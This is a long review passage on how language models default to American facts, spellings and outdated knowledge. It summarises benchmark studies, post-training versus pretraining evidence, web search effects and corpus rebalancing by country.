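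## Tests of finished models: which country's facts they assume and how old they are

A model can understand a question from a user in Britain or Nigeria and still answer with American facts. This is easiest to detect with questions whose correct answer varies by country but which don't name one. For example, the national emergency phone number is 911 in the United States and Mexico, 112 in Spain and 999 in Britain.

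### Questions that leave out the country

In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) built a test called LocQA from 44 such questions, on subjects including public holidays, electric plugs and the legal drinking age. Translators put the questions into 12 languages, and annotators supplied the answers for 49 locales. Each locale pairs a language with a country, so the United States counts once for English and once for Spanish. The researchers put the questions to 32 models. They also used one of these models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to identify which of the listed answers each response had given as correct. People who checked 80 of its judgments agreed with 92% of them.

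Simply counting American answers would overstate the skew, because some of them are also right elsewhere. LocQA's measure of US bias therefore subtracts the share that would be expected anyway:

US bias = observed share of US answers − expected share of US answers

The observed share is the proportion of questions for which the response includes the US answer. The expected share is the proportion of a language's locales whose answer matches the US one, averaged over the questions. Portuguese has two locales, Brazil and Portugal, so each question counts as 0, ½ or 1 in that average, depending on whether neither, one or both locales share the US answer. Averaged over the 32 models and the 11 languages other than English, the observed share was 50% and the expected share 26%. The difference, 24 percentage points, is the US bias.

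An extra American answer does little harm when the model also gives the right local one, as happened in 17.5% of responses. When asked in Korean for a telephone country code, for example, one model listed the codes for South Korea, the United States and Japan. In 6.5% of responses, the American answer replaced the local one. One model, asked in French when the constitution was signed, gave the date of the US Constitution, 17 September 1787. In another 8.7%, the model chose an answer that is right in the United States and in some, but not all, of the other countries where the language is spoken. For example, a question in Spanish was answered with 911, which is the emergency number in Mexico but not in Spain. About one response in 15 was therefore definitely wrong, as was an unknown share of the 8.7%, depending on where the users live.

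The models' scores ranged from about 0 for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4, but a low score doesn't prove that a model gives the right answers for its users' countries. Gemini found none of the listed answers in 18.2% of responses, ranging from 5% to 51% between models. A model that avoids concrete answers gives the American one less often, which lowers its measured US bias. When Mor-Lan and colleagues excluded these responses, the ranking of the models stayed broadly similar (a rank correlation of 0.81).

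The subject of the question also matters. On questions about the state and the country, such as the currency or the number of seats in parliament, models gave the US answer 41% of the time, against an expected 10%. On questions about language, they gave it 69% of the time, against an expected 46%. Some of the language questions, such as those about the first letter of the alphabet and the usual word order, have the same answer in Britain as in the US, so this gap is not specific to the US. The gap on legal questions was only 5 points, but LocQA has few of these, and the US answer was right in more than half of the cases.

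### Which English-speaking country

LocQA's measure of US bias excludes English because an American answer is one of the expected ones in that language. To compare countries that share a language, Mor-Lan and colleagues divided each country's share of the models' answers by its share of the answers in the dataset. A ratio above 1 means models favoured the country. In English, models over-represented the United States and under-represented South Africa, New Zealand and Australia.

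The test does not directly cover the user in Lagos, because its English list leaves out Nigeria, where English is mostly a second language. Mor-Lan and colleagues looked for countries with at least a million native speakers of a language, which for English gave them Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, South Africa, Britain and the United States. India appears only under Hindi.

Across languages spoken in several countries, the ratio was on average 0.19 higher for each tenfold increase in a country's number of speakers, which explained 41% of the variation. The United States has roughly 60 times as many English speakers as New Zealand, so by this estimate its ratio would be about 0.34 higher.

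Whether that counts as unfair depends on the baseline, as it did for the corpora. LocQA weights every country equally, so by its standard a neutral model would give New Zealand's answer as often as the American one. But a model that knew nothing about its user would be right most often if it always gave the American answer, because well over half of the English speakers in those seven countries are American. New Zealanders would then get the wrong emergency number every time. The only ways to avoid this trade-off are to list several answers or to ask where the user is.

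### Knowing a fact and choosing it

A model that gives 911 as the emergency number to someone in New Zealand may not have learned the local number, or it may have learned it but not output it. Repeating the question with the country named can distinguish the two cases, because a correct answer shows that the model had learned the number.

Many tests of local knowledge name the place in the question, so they cannot detect whether a model assumes the wrong country when no place is given. *Place Matters* (2025), for instance, names Los Angeles, London or Sydney in each of its legal questions and asks for the law that supports the answer. A model could answer every question correctly and still apply Californian law when a Londoner asks for advice without saying where they live.

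Mor-Lan and colleagues repeated their questions with a label such as "Locale: Mexico" in front. Among models that got more than 70% right, the more accurate ones tended to give the US answer in a larger share of their errors (a correlation of 0.64). A more accurate model can still make fewer of these American errors overall, because it makes fewer errors of any kind. For example, if a model is right 70% of the time and 20% of its errors are American, American errors make up 6% of its answers. If another model is right 90% of the time and 40% of its errors are American, they make up 4%. The correlation does suggest that as models improve, American errors decline more slowly than other errors.

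In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) directly measured the gap between knowing a local answer and choosing it when no country is named. When asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, GPT-4o answered "orange". When asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered "green", which is the usual colour there. They then gave seven models questions with two possible answers, such as an American name and a Russian one, and asked which was more likely "here". One version of the question was in English and began with a sentence such as "I live in Russia", while the other was in Russian and named no country. A model that picked the local answer 90% of the time in the first version and 60% in the second would have a gap of 30 points.

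The gap was usually more than 10 points and reached 68 for one small model in Bengali. It was smaller in larger models, averaging 37 points for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 20 with 70 billion. Part of the gap could come from the change of language, because a model that reads Bengali poorly will do worse in Bengali whatever it knows about Bangladesh. But the gap fell sharply when the researchers put a single local word, such as the name of a dish or a city, in front of the question. One added word can't improve a model's Bengali, so most of the failure must have been in choosing which country's answer to give. The mixture formula also predicts this. The results on LocalNewsQA fit this explanation less well, because the small models tested there mostly kept the same answer even when the prompt named the other country.

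### What a forced choice can create

Models tested on LocQA could answer in any form, including by listing several countries. Other tests require the model to pick one country, which changes what they measure.

*Regional Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the results of 100 prompts put to ten models in the summer of 2024. A typical prompt describes two football teams, Spain and India, with equally talented players, asks which will win, and adds "Answer in a single word." Each model's score is the number of prompts on which it named a region, divided by ten. GPT-3.5 scored 9.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 2.5.

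The study calls this regional bias, but the score ignores which region the model chose. A model that always picked the European option would score 10, and so would one that picked at random. The results are therefore not evidence that models favour any particular country. The prompts also allow a model either to follow the instruction or to decline to guess, so GPT-3.5's high score may largely reflect a tendency to follow instructions. The results do show that some models will pick a job candidate by country without grounds, which would be harmful in a real hiring tool.

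Even when a test records the direction of a preference, that preference may depend on the answers offered. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, re-examined an earlier finding that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. They had GPT-4o compare every pair among 11 countries on two answer scales. On a four-point scale with no middle option, it ranked some countries above others. On a five-point scale that included "No preference", it chose that option for every pair, and all 11 countries scored exactly 0.50. The ranking appeared only when GPT-4o had no way to decline, so it can't be treated as the model's unforced answer. It may still reflect something in the training text, since post-training could have taught GPT-4o to answer that it has no preference.

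Forcing a choice also affects which country's rules a model applies. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave seven models 60 short prompts about public institutions, such as "Legal protections for freedom of expression", in English and Chinese. A bilingual annotator labelled all 2,520 answers by the country whose rules they described, and a second one agreed with 83% of the labels in a sample. The table shows how the four American models responded to the English prompts.

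| Content of the answer | No added instruction | Told to give only one answer |
|---|---|---|
| US rules | 29.2% | 69.6% |
| Another single country's rules | 1.2% | 22.0% |
| Several countries compared | 35.0% | 0.8% |
| General principles only | 34.6% | 7.5% |

The instruction more than doubled the share of answers based on US rules, and for the three Chinese models that share rose from 16.1% to 81.1%. It also led the American models to use countries they hardly ever used otherwise. Among answers that relied on one country, the US share fell from 96% to 76%. The results with the instruction are therefore not just a scaled-up version of the results without it.

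The first column is a better guide to an ordinary chat, in which a careful answer can compare countries. The second is closer to the case of a voice assistant or form-filling program, which has to commit to one answer. Neither gives the rate for real users, who write fuller questions and often reveal where they are. Wang and Suresh also say that they infer the harm, and that they did not observe whether anyone noticed the wrong country's rules or acted on them.

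### Superseded medical conclusions

Age causes a similar problem. The right answer to "Does this treatment work?" can depend on the year of the evidence, and people who ask rarely mention a year. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) tested this with reviews by the Cochrane Collaboration, which gathers the studies on a medical question, draws a conclusion and often updates it later. The researchers used GPT-4o mini to turn review abstracts from 2000 to January 2024 into 16,501 questions, each with one of three verdicts (supported, refuted or not enough information). Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 of the questions more than once, and the verdict had changed on 512 of those. Two annotators checked every change by hand.

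One of these questions is whether long-term antibiotics help prevent repeated urinary infections in children. A 2011 review found too little evidence to say. By 2019 the reviewers had concluded that the drugs may reduce the risk, though perhaps only slightly.

Vladika and colleagues asked eight models for a verdict on each of the 512 questions and compared each answer with the latest verdict and the one before it. The F1 scores below, on a scale of 0 to 100, are averages over the three possible verdicts.

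| Model | F1, outdated verdicts | F1, latest verdicts | Answers matching the outdated verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.1 | 31.1 | 39.4% |
| Mistral 24B | 33.9 | 33.7 | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.7 | 34.1 | 32.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30.8 | 26.0 | 35.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.9 | 32.2 | 40.6% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 29.3 | 33.2 | 32.0% |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 35.9 | 33.1 | 37.3% |
| BioMistral 7B | 36.3 | 35.3 | 37.1% |

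The researchers conclude that all eight models rely on outdated knowledge. The last column is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because with three possible verdicts, a model guessing at random would match the outdated one 33% of the time. The models' F1 scores are all close to 33, about what random guessing would give on either set of verdicts, so the models showed little sign of knowing either the old or the new conclusions on these questions.

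Comparing the two sets of verdicts can also make a model's tendency to favor one answer look like knowledge, because the most common change was from "not enough information" to a definite verdict. A model that called every treatment "supported" would match 30% of the outdated verdicts and 43% of the latest ones, so it would seem up to date. One that always answered "not enough information" would match 46% and 31%, so it would seem outdated. Llama 3.3's apparent advantage on recent evidence could come from a tendency to answer "supported".

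The study also has better evidence. Vladika and colleagues read the models' explanations and found that references to old studies were the most common reason for a wrong verdict. In the full set of questions, average F1 was lower for every year after 2016 than for any earlier year. Most of the latest verdicts date from before 2023, so the training cutoff can't fully explain the drop for most of the models. But later questions may be harder, and only about 92% of the verdicts in the full set are accurate.

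So these models probably gave some outdated medical answers, but the study doesn't show how many or measure harm to patients. Recommending a treatment later found not to work is much more dangerous than still reporting too little evidence for one with a small proven benefit. Adding a date to the question would help here, as naming a country does in LocQA. If a model gave the right verdict for both 2011 and 2019 when asked about each year, its problem would be defaulting to the wrong verdict when the question has no date.

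### Scores that depend on the year of the questions

Thomas and colleagues trained a small model for each snapshot year and also tested finished models on material from different years. They used 12 benchmarks with dated items and 19 open models from the Qwen3, OLMo 2, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 families. Six of the 19 were versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering. They also ran two versions of GPT-5.6 on two of the benchmarks. None of the models could search the web.

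Both GPT-5.6 models did better on the later years of StreamingQA, which has questions about news from 2007 to 2020, but worse on later papers in SCIDOCA, where a model matches a scientific paper's missing citations to a list of candidates. That list contains every paper cited in the article, so if later articles cite more papers, the task gets harder regardless of what the model knows. SCIDOCA ends in 2025, before GPT-5.6 Sol's stated cutoff, so a lack of later training text can't explain that model's lower scores on later papers.

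Several of the other benchmarks also supply the text needed to answer the question. The financial questions come with the company's report, and the biomedical ones with the relevant passages. One benchmark only checks whether a summary has three bullet points and at most 50 words. Changes in these scores reflect everything about the questions that varies from year to year, including length, subject and difficulty, so they don't measure how outdated a model's facts are.

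This still matters to anyone choosing a model, because benchmarks usually pool all their years into one average. Suppose a model scores 50, 54, 58 and 62 on questions from four successive years, and then 66 on the next. The average of the first four scores is 56, which is 10 points below the fifth, while the fourth score is only 4 points below it. Thomas and colleagues found the same pattern in real scores. Over the 12 benchmarks, the latest year's score differed from the next year's by 2.0 points on average, while the average of all earlier years differed from it by 3.1. For LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems released month by month, the differences were 8.5 and 15.5 points. Some of the older programming problems may have been in the training data, which would inflate the average, but the latest month's score was still the better predictor when the researchers used only problems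 from after each model's cutoff.

An error of a point or two is often harmless, but it can reverse a ranking. In a test of sorting scientific papers by subject from their titles, Llama 3.1 70B ranked first by the all-years average for each of 11 years, but the reasoning version of Qwen3 32B was actually the best model in ten of them. The error in this case leads to a poor choice of model. A separate test would be needed to show whether that choice also leads to more outdated answers.

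### Whether web search helps

Many chatbots can now search the web, which might fix both problems. The most direct evidence on the country problem comes from *WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), which collected real English questions that people asked chatbots between 2023 and 2025. *WildSEEK* tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on these questions, with and without search. A smaller model then judged whether each answer assumed American laws, institutions or norms when the question named no place.

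Without search, 9.13% of the answers did. This is far below the rates in LocQA and in Wang and Suresh's test, partly because many real questions, such as which foods are high in protein, have much the same answer everywhere. It is probably the best available estimate of how often users meet the problem, though people who ask mainly about tax and employment law would meet it more often.

With search, the rate rose to 13.13%. Only Gemini improved significantly. The researchers tested only for improvement, so the rate could really have risen for GPT-5.4 and Claude even though their results were "not significant". The combined figure deserves some caution, because the same table shows flattering and uncritical answers more than doubling with search, while the paper's text lists them among the clearest improvements. Even so, there is no sign that search generally removes the American default.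 That makes sense if the model does not know where the user is, because an English search for parental leave rules that names no country may return mostly American pages, giving the model even more American text to draw on. A commercial chatbot that passes the user's location to its search tool might do better, but Ceron and colleagues gave the models nothing beyond the question.

Search has a better chance of correcting outdated facts, since the newer fact is usually somewhere on the web. In experiments by Lazaridou and colleagues, the age of the training text stopped mattering once the model had the relevant article to read. Vladika and colleagues tried a simple version of this by adding the abstract of the first result from PubMed, a database of medical papers, to each of their 512 questions. The F1 on the latest verdicts rose for all five models, from 3 points for DeepSeek-V3 to 16 for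 Qwen 2.5, but the best score was only 42. The first result may not have been the latest review or have addressed exactly the same question, so a search that favoured recent reviews would probably do better.

The evidence that search helps is weaker for general questions. Ceron and colleagues scored answers to factual questions with an automatic fact-checker. Search raised Gemini's average score from 0.867 to 0.916, left GPT-5.4's almost unchanged at about 0.89, and lowered Claude's from 0.878 to 0.852. But they didn't select questions whose answers had recently changed. An old page is as good as a new one for finding out when a country passed its first child labour law, so search has little to correct on a question like that.

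## Studies that trace the skew to pretraining text or to later training

If three quarters of the spellings in a corpus are American and a chatbot trained on it usually writes American English, the chatbot could have learned the habit from the corpus or from the people who wrote and graded its example dialogues. In the experiments on years and continents, changing the pretraining text did change what small models predicted. Most of those models never went through post-training, however, so their results can't show how much of the difference would remain afterward.

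### Counting the documents behind an answer

Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, used a method called MEMOED to search Dolma, the publicly searchable pretraining corpus of the open model OLMo-7B. They gave the model prompts such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat" for 110 cultures, and collected 300 continuations per culture about food and 300 about clothing. A second model then extracted the dishes and garments mentioned in the continuations.

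Next they looked for documents that could have taught OLMo to link an item with a culture. A document qualified if it mentioned both within 2,048 tokens, the most OLMo can read at once, and mentioned that culture at least as often as all the others combined. If it mentioned the culture only half as often as the others, the two names had to be within two sentences of each other. Each item then got a score for each culture:

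contribution score = documents linking the item to the culture / all documents containing the item

Suppose 1,000 documents mention miso soup, and 300 of them link it to Japan and 10 to Brazil. The scores are 0.30 and 0.01. Li and colleagues counted an item as memorised for a culture if its score was at least 2.6 standard deviations above the average for all the cultures for which OLMo had produced that item. (For items produced for five cultures or fewer, they chose the highest score.)

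Cultures that appeared in more documents had more memorised items, with a rank correlation of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. This is evidence that the skew comes from pretraining text, but the method may have created part of the correlation. A culture that appears in many documents will appear near any given dish more often by chance, which raises its score.

Even when the prompt named a culture, OLMo mostly answered with generic items, meaning those it produced for more than half of the cultures. Generic foods such as "chicken" and "rice" were only 4% of the distinct food items but made up 79% of the responses. The more often a generic item appeared in Dolma, the more cultures OLMo produced it for (a correlation of 0.52 for food and 0.55 for clothing). Memorised items made up only 4% of food responses and under 1% of clothing responses.

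Nigeria was among the five cultures with the most memorised dishes, although the audits located very few Nigerian pages. This is probably because MEMOED counts documents about a culture, wherever their authors live. A model can learn about jollof rice from a recipe site in Ohio without learning how Nigerians write. The study therefore can't show that a shortage of Nigerian authors causes the skew. It also covers only one family of models.

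### When more mentions do not help

*On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (Naous and Xu, 2025) tested whether models do best on the names that appear most often in their training text, as they should if a shortage of text were the whole explanation. It used 58,086 Arab and Western names of people, places, dishes and other things, each in both Arabic and English. The models had to pick out the name from a passage. In Arabic, Llama 3.3 70B found 81% of Arab place names and 96% of Western ones. In English, it found 99% of the Arab place names and nearly 100% of the Western ones.

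Naous and Xu could not search the models' own training data, so they counted the names in mC4, the multilingual successor to C4. The models generally performed best on names with about 1,000 to 100,000 mentions. They often performed poorly on very rare names, but they also did worse on names with more than a million mentions, especially in Arabic.

Many of the most frequent Arab names are also ordinary words. "Makloube", the name of a dish, also means "flipped". Among the most frequent Arab place names, the largest models found close to 90% of those with a single meaning but at most about 70% of the ambiguous ones. Western names written in Arabic script seldom have a second meaning, so models can do better on them even without having seen more Western text.

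Shared scripts and tokenization make this worse. Farsi and Urdu use the Arabic script, so a name can match a common word in another language. The name of one Moroccan town, for example, is also the Farsi word for "weight". Models did worst on names that their tokenizer kept as a single token, particularly ambiguous ones, perhaps because the same token has to represent both the name and the ordinary word.

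A word's frequency can therefore be a poor measure of how much a model could have learned about the thing the word names. English has similar but rarer cases, such as the British place names Reading and Bath. The study mostly measures whether models recognise a name, not which country they assume when nobody names one.

Some apparent cultural skew may also come from the test used to measure it. On surveys of values, language models tend to give answers close to those of Western populations, and researchers have often blamed the training data. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) reports the same pattern in models from several countries, and a model adapted to Arabic did not move towards Arab values. The paper attributes the result mainly to the survey, which consists of ten questions in English. If so, it is too early to look for the cause in the corpus.

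### Political preferences before and after post-training

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, make the most direct case that the skew comes from post-training. They compared seven base models with their chat versions, using short scenarios in which two countries clash, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft. Each model had to choose which country had acted more justifiably and, in a separate question, which had acted less justifiably. They kept the 31 of 79 scenarios in which the two questions usually produced opposite answers.

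Preferences are in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. Zero means no preference, and +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in favor of China. The table shows the four Chinese-made models, prompted in English.

| Model | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.15 | +2.91 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| GLM 4 9B | −1.47 | −0.10 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | −0.47 | −0.72 |

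Qwen went from almost no preference to odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. All three Western-made models shifted against China, by 0.72 to 2.04. Six of the seven shifts were toward the developer's country or region, with Yi the exception.

Six of seven shifts fitting the pattern is weak evidence of a general rule. If each shift were equally likely to go either way, a result at least this lopsided would occur 12.5% of the time. A test that also uses the size of the shifts gives p = 0.032, but with only seven models. The GLM base model also weakens the evidence because it already had a strong preference and may have been trained on some instruction-style data. Without GLM, five of six shifts fit the pattern, and a result at least that lopsided would occur by chance 22% of the time.

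Base models may also have preferences that this test does not detect. Mistral's base model gave the letters A and B a combined probability of only 0.04%, so its answers reveal almost nothing about its preferences. Qwen's base model put nearly all its probability on the two letters, but it could still have chosen between them without using what it had learned about the countries. Post-training might then have taught it to apply an existing preference to multiple-choice questions. Bladon and Bent acknowledge they can't rule this out.

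Even Qwen's preference weakened when it could explain its reasoning before choosing. Its log-odds fell from +2.91 to +0.84, and its final choices were split almost evenly. The study shows a large change in how Qwen answers one kind of question, but it doesn't establish that geopolitical bias in general begins in post-training.

Research on domestic politics points to pretraining text instead. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) classified samples of the documents used to train three open model families, then compared the documents' positions with the models' answers to 239 statements from European voting guides. Across eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, the two correlated at 0.88, and the correlation was already present in most of the base models.

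That is evidence of a political pattern before post-training, but it doesn't show which text caused it. The positions expressed in the pretraining corpora were very similar on the eight issues, so a model's answers would probably have correlated almost as well with a corpus it wasn't trained on. Left-leaning documents also outnumbered right-leaning ones at both stages, by 1.8 to 1 in OLMo 3's main pretraining corpus and 6.3 to 1 in its instruction data, which makes the effects of the two stages hard to separate.

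Finding no link to post-training data can be uninformative if that data contains few relevant documents. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) reports no significant correlation between an earlier OLMo model's views on US Supreme Court cases and its post-training data. But the instruction data contained relevant documents for only 15 of the 32 cases, and the preference data for only 10.

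### American spelling at both stages

Nayeem and Rafiei have evidence from both pretraining and later training on the choice between "color" and "colour". They compared matched sentences to measure how much higher a model's loss was for the British form. The table gives that gap per token for five model families.

| Family | Base model | Post-trained model | Base gap as a share of the post-trained gap |
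|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.189 | 0.264 | 72% |
| StableLM 2 | 0.210 | 0.400 | 53% |
| Ministral 3 | 0.213 | 0.234 | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 0.226 | 0.340 | 66% |
| Falcon3 | 0.303 | 0.420 | 72% |

In all five model families, more than half of the final gap was already present in the base model, before post-training began, so the preference for American forms probably comes mostly from pretraining. This is stronger evidence than the match between the corpora and the chatbots' answers, because it comes from comparing the same models before and after post-training.

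The increase after post-training could have two causes. The dialogues and preference judgments might contain more American forms than the web pages did. Alternatively, post-training might make forms that were already likely even more likely, much as a lower temperature does, which would widen the gap even if the post-training text contained no American spellings. Testing word pairs unrelated to place, such as a common word and a rarer synonym, would help distinguish these causes. If those gaps grew by the same proportion, the second explanation would be better.

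Nayeem and Rafiei also audited 21 public post-training datasets and found 28.9 million occurrences of the words on their list, of which 76.17% were American forms. When averaged over word pairs instead, spelling in these datasets was 88.55% American, compared with 75.12% in C4 by the same measure. The post-training text therefore seems more American than C4, but the comparison is inexact because the smaller datasets contain fewer of the rare words.

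The overall figure also depends heavily on OpenOrca, which supplied 37% of the occurrences. Without it, the American share would be about 79%. Collections of tasks for instruction tuning were the least American kind of data, at 71.77%, while chat dialogues were 84.35% American. Chat data is closer to what a chatbot writes, so the overall average may understate the skew that matters most to users.

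The American share ranged from 65.29% in Databricks Dolly 15k, written by the company's employees, to 89.72% in WizardLM Evol-Instruct v2, written mostly by a chatbot. Human authorship doesn't guarantee a low share. Volunteers wrote the OpenAssistant conversations, which were 83.08% American. Machine-written dialogues make it harder to separate the effects of pretraining and post-training. If one chatbot learns American spelling from web pages and then writes training dialogues for another, the second acquires the skew during post-training, even though the skew came from the first chatbot's pretraining corpus.

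### Longer lists of countries

Post-training affects factual answers in another way. Mor-Lan and colleagues asked base models and their instruction-tuned versions LocQA's questions, which don't specify a country. They placed three neutral examples, such as simple arithmetic, before each question so that the base models would follow the format.

Instruction tuning increased US bias in every model family but tended to reduce regional bias, the uneven treatment of countries that share a language. Mor-Lan and colleagues trace both changes to the number of valid answers in each response, which rose with instruction tuning in every model. Models with a larger increase in valid answers also had a larger rise in US bias (correlation 0.95). The correlation with the fall in regional bias was weaker (0.47) and could be due to chance.

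A longer list of answers counts towards US bias whenever it includes the American answer, even if it also includes the correct local one, so much of the measured increase may come from a change in answer style. A better test of harm would be whether instruction tuning makes models give the American answer instead of the local one more often.

The style alone doesn't explain why the United States appears on the list so often, since a model answering in Korean could add Japan or Australia instead. Pretraining may have made the United States the most likely addition, and post-training may then have encouraged the model to add something. Consistent with this, larger base models had more US bias than smaller ones before instruction tuning.

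### Why the answer depends on the behaviour

Post-training has several stages, which can have different effects. The developer of OLMo 3 released copies of the model after each stage. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example answers, direct preference optimisation trains it to favour the better of two answers, and a final stage of reinforcement learning rewards answers that a program can check.

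Tests of these copies found that different behaviours appeared at different stages. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) found that age bias in hiring worsened during supervised fine-tuning and hardly changed afterwards. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) found that a preference for harmless options appeared mainly during preference optimisation. This preference did not appear in a version of OLMo trained for step-by-step reasoning, which went through the same stages with different preference data, so the content of the examples evidently mattered more than the type of stage. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) found that what it calls deep bias was mostly present after pretraining, while shallow bias grew at every later stage.

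None of these tests measured geographic or temporal skew, but there is reason to expect the same variety. OLMo 3's main pretraining corpus takes up about 4 terabytes, roughly 1,000 times as much as its instruction and preference data together, going by the sizes Ceron and colleagues list. A model can't learn the names of most Nigerian dishes or the rules of most countries' tax systems from a dataset that small, but it can easily learn habits that apply to almost every answer, such as following a house style for spelling, comparing several countries or declining to take sides.

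Local facts and cultural associations probably come mainly from pretraining, while post-training has more influence on which of them a model mentions. Spelling probably depends on both stages. Political preferences are harder to predict, because a developer can train a model to avoid certain positions or change its views accidentally while pursuing another goal.

### An experiment that would separate the stages

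Comparing base and tuned models can mislead, as research on cognitive biases shows. These biases are errors of judgment, such as preferring a treatment with "90% survival" to one with "10% mortality". *Instructed to Bias* (2023) found little or no such bias in base models and much more after instruction tuning or training on human feedback, which suggested that later training was the source.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B on each of two instruction datasets, with three random seeds per combination, and measured 32 biases in every resulting model. Models that shared a base had more similar biases than models that shared instruction data. On a scale from −1 to 1 that measures how distinct the groups are, grouping by base model scored 0.104 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.028. Both scores are low,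 but the same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned.

Both findings can be true if instruction tuning brings out biases whose pattern depends on the base model. But the swap does not show that the pretraining text was responsible, because OLMo and T5 also differ in design and size.

An experiment on geographic skew would need to vary the text in both pretraining and post-training and keep everything else the same. Researchers could pretrain one model on mostly American text and another on mostly British text, then apply the same two kinds of post-training to separate copies of each model. The table shows invented results for the share of American spellings in the finished models' answers.

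| Pretraining text | American post-training | British post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly American | 90% | 50% |
| Mostly British | 60% | 20% |

In this example, changing the pretraining text alters the share by 30 points, and changing the post-training text alters it by 40. If the first base model had used American spellings 75% of the time, a researcher who had only that model and its American chat version would see a rise to 90% and might conclude that post-training matters little. The comparison correctly measures the effect of the American post-training, but not the effect that British post-training would have had.

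The models would need the same tokenizer, the same amount of text, and several training runs each, so that chance differences between runs aren't mistaken for effects of the data. People in each country would have to write the dialogues and judge the answers, because dialogues from an existing chatbot would carry over the skew from its training. Testing every model on both facts and spelling after each training stage would show whether training affects the two differently. The tests would also have to work equally well on base and chat models, unlike the multiple-choice questions about China.

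Existing models could help separate the effects of pretraining and later training. For geographic skew, researchers could post-train each of Mukherjee and colleagues' single-continent models on data from the other continents. For temporal skew, they could use Yan and colleagues' yearly models, each of which was trained on pretraining text and instructions from the same period. Swapping the instructions between the 2013 and 2024 models would begin to show how much each stage contributes to temporal skew.

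## Trials of remedies

Developers can try to reduce a skew without knowing which stage of training caused it. They can change the corpus, train an existing model further, or add information to the prompt. Changing the corpus could in principle fix the most, but researchers have tested it least because each test requires pretraining a model from scratch.

### Documenting place and date

A developer needs some record of where and when each page was written to balance a corpus by country or year, though documentation alone doesn't change a model. The easiest step is to keep the page's address, the collection date and the date of last change reported by the server, all of which a crawl already provides. Several well-known corpora, including the Pile, lack even the addresses.

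European Union law requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content that follows the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The summary must list the websites that supplied the most data, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, and give the latest date on which the company collected data, according to ISMS.online's *What is the Content Training Summary Template?* The requirement took effect in August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older models. The EU's AI Office has been able to check compliance since August 2026, and Mondaq reports possible fines of €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

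Outsiders will learn little about skew from these two items. The largest websites are a small part of most web corpora, and many have .com addresses, which do not identify a country. The latest collection date, like a snapshot date, does not show when the pages were written. A corpus collected in 2026 could consist largely of pages from 2019 and still satisfy the rule. A count of tokens by estimated country and year of writing, along with the estimation method, would be far more informative.

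### Sampling by country

Once pages have country labels, a developer can sample more pages from under-represented countries. Researchers do not appear to have tried this on a web corpus and then tested the trained model's spelling or knowledge of facts. In the closest experiments, Mukherjee and colleagues left whole continents out of a news corpus. Those results don't show how much a model gains when a country's share rises from 1% to 5%.

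Scarce text soon has to be repeated. If a training run uses D tokens in total, a country should supply a share h of them, and the corpus has U tokens from that country, the number of passes through the country's text is

r = h × D / U

The table applies this to a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the size of FineWeb. It assumes that each country's share of the text equals its share of the located sites in *AboutMe*, which is 0.46% for Nigeria, 5.2% for India and 12.4% for Britain. The target shares are invented.

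| Country | Target share | Passes in a run of 1 trillion tokens | Passes in a run of 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 5% | 0.7 | 10.9 |
| India | 15% | 0.2 | 2.9 |
| Britain | 25% | 0.1 | 2.0 |

Meeting all three targets would cut the American share from 46% to about 31%, if every other country's share shrank in proportion. The shorter run needs no repetition because it uses only a fifteenth of the corpus. The longer run, which is about as long as the pretraining of Llama 3.1 8B, has to go through the Nigerian text almost eleven times. The model would train on the same pages even more often than that, since FineWeb keeps copies of a page from different snapshots. If the average Nigerian page appears in three snapshots, the model would train on it more than thirty times.

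Whether eleven passes are too many depends on what else is in the training data. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) recounts an older rule of thumb that up to about four passes are as good as new text. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) compared models trained on repeated text with models trained on fresh text, and found that a token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. The average repeated token fell to half the value of a fresh one after four or five passes in short training runs, and after about ten in runs with 300 tokens per parameter. When the amount of text was fixed, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion.

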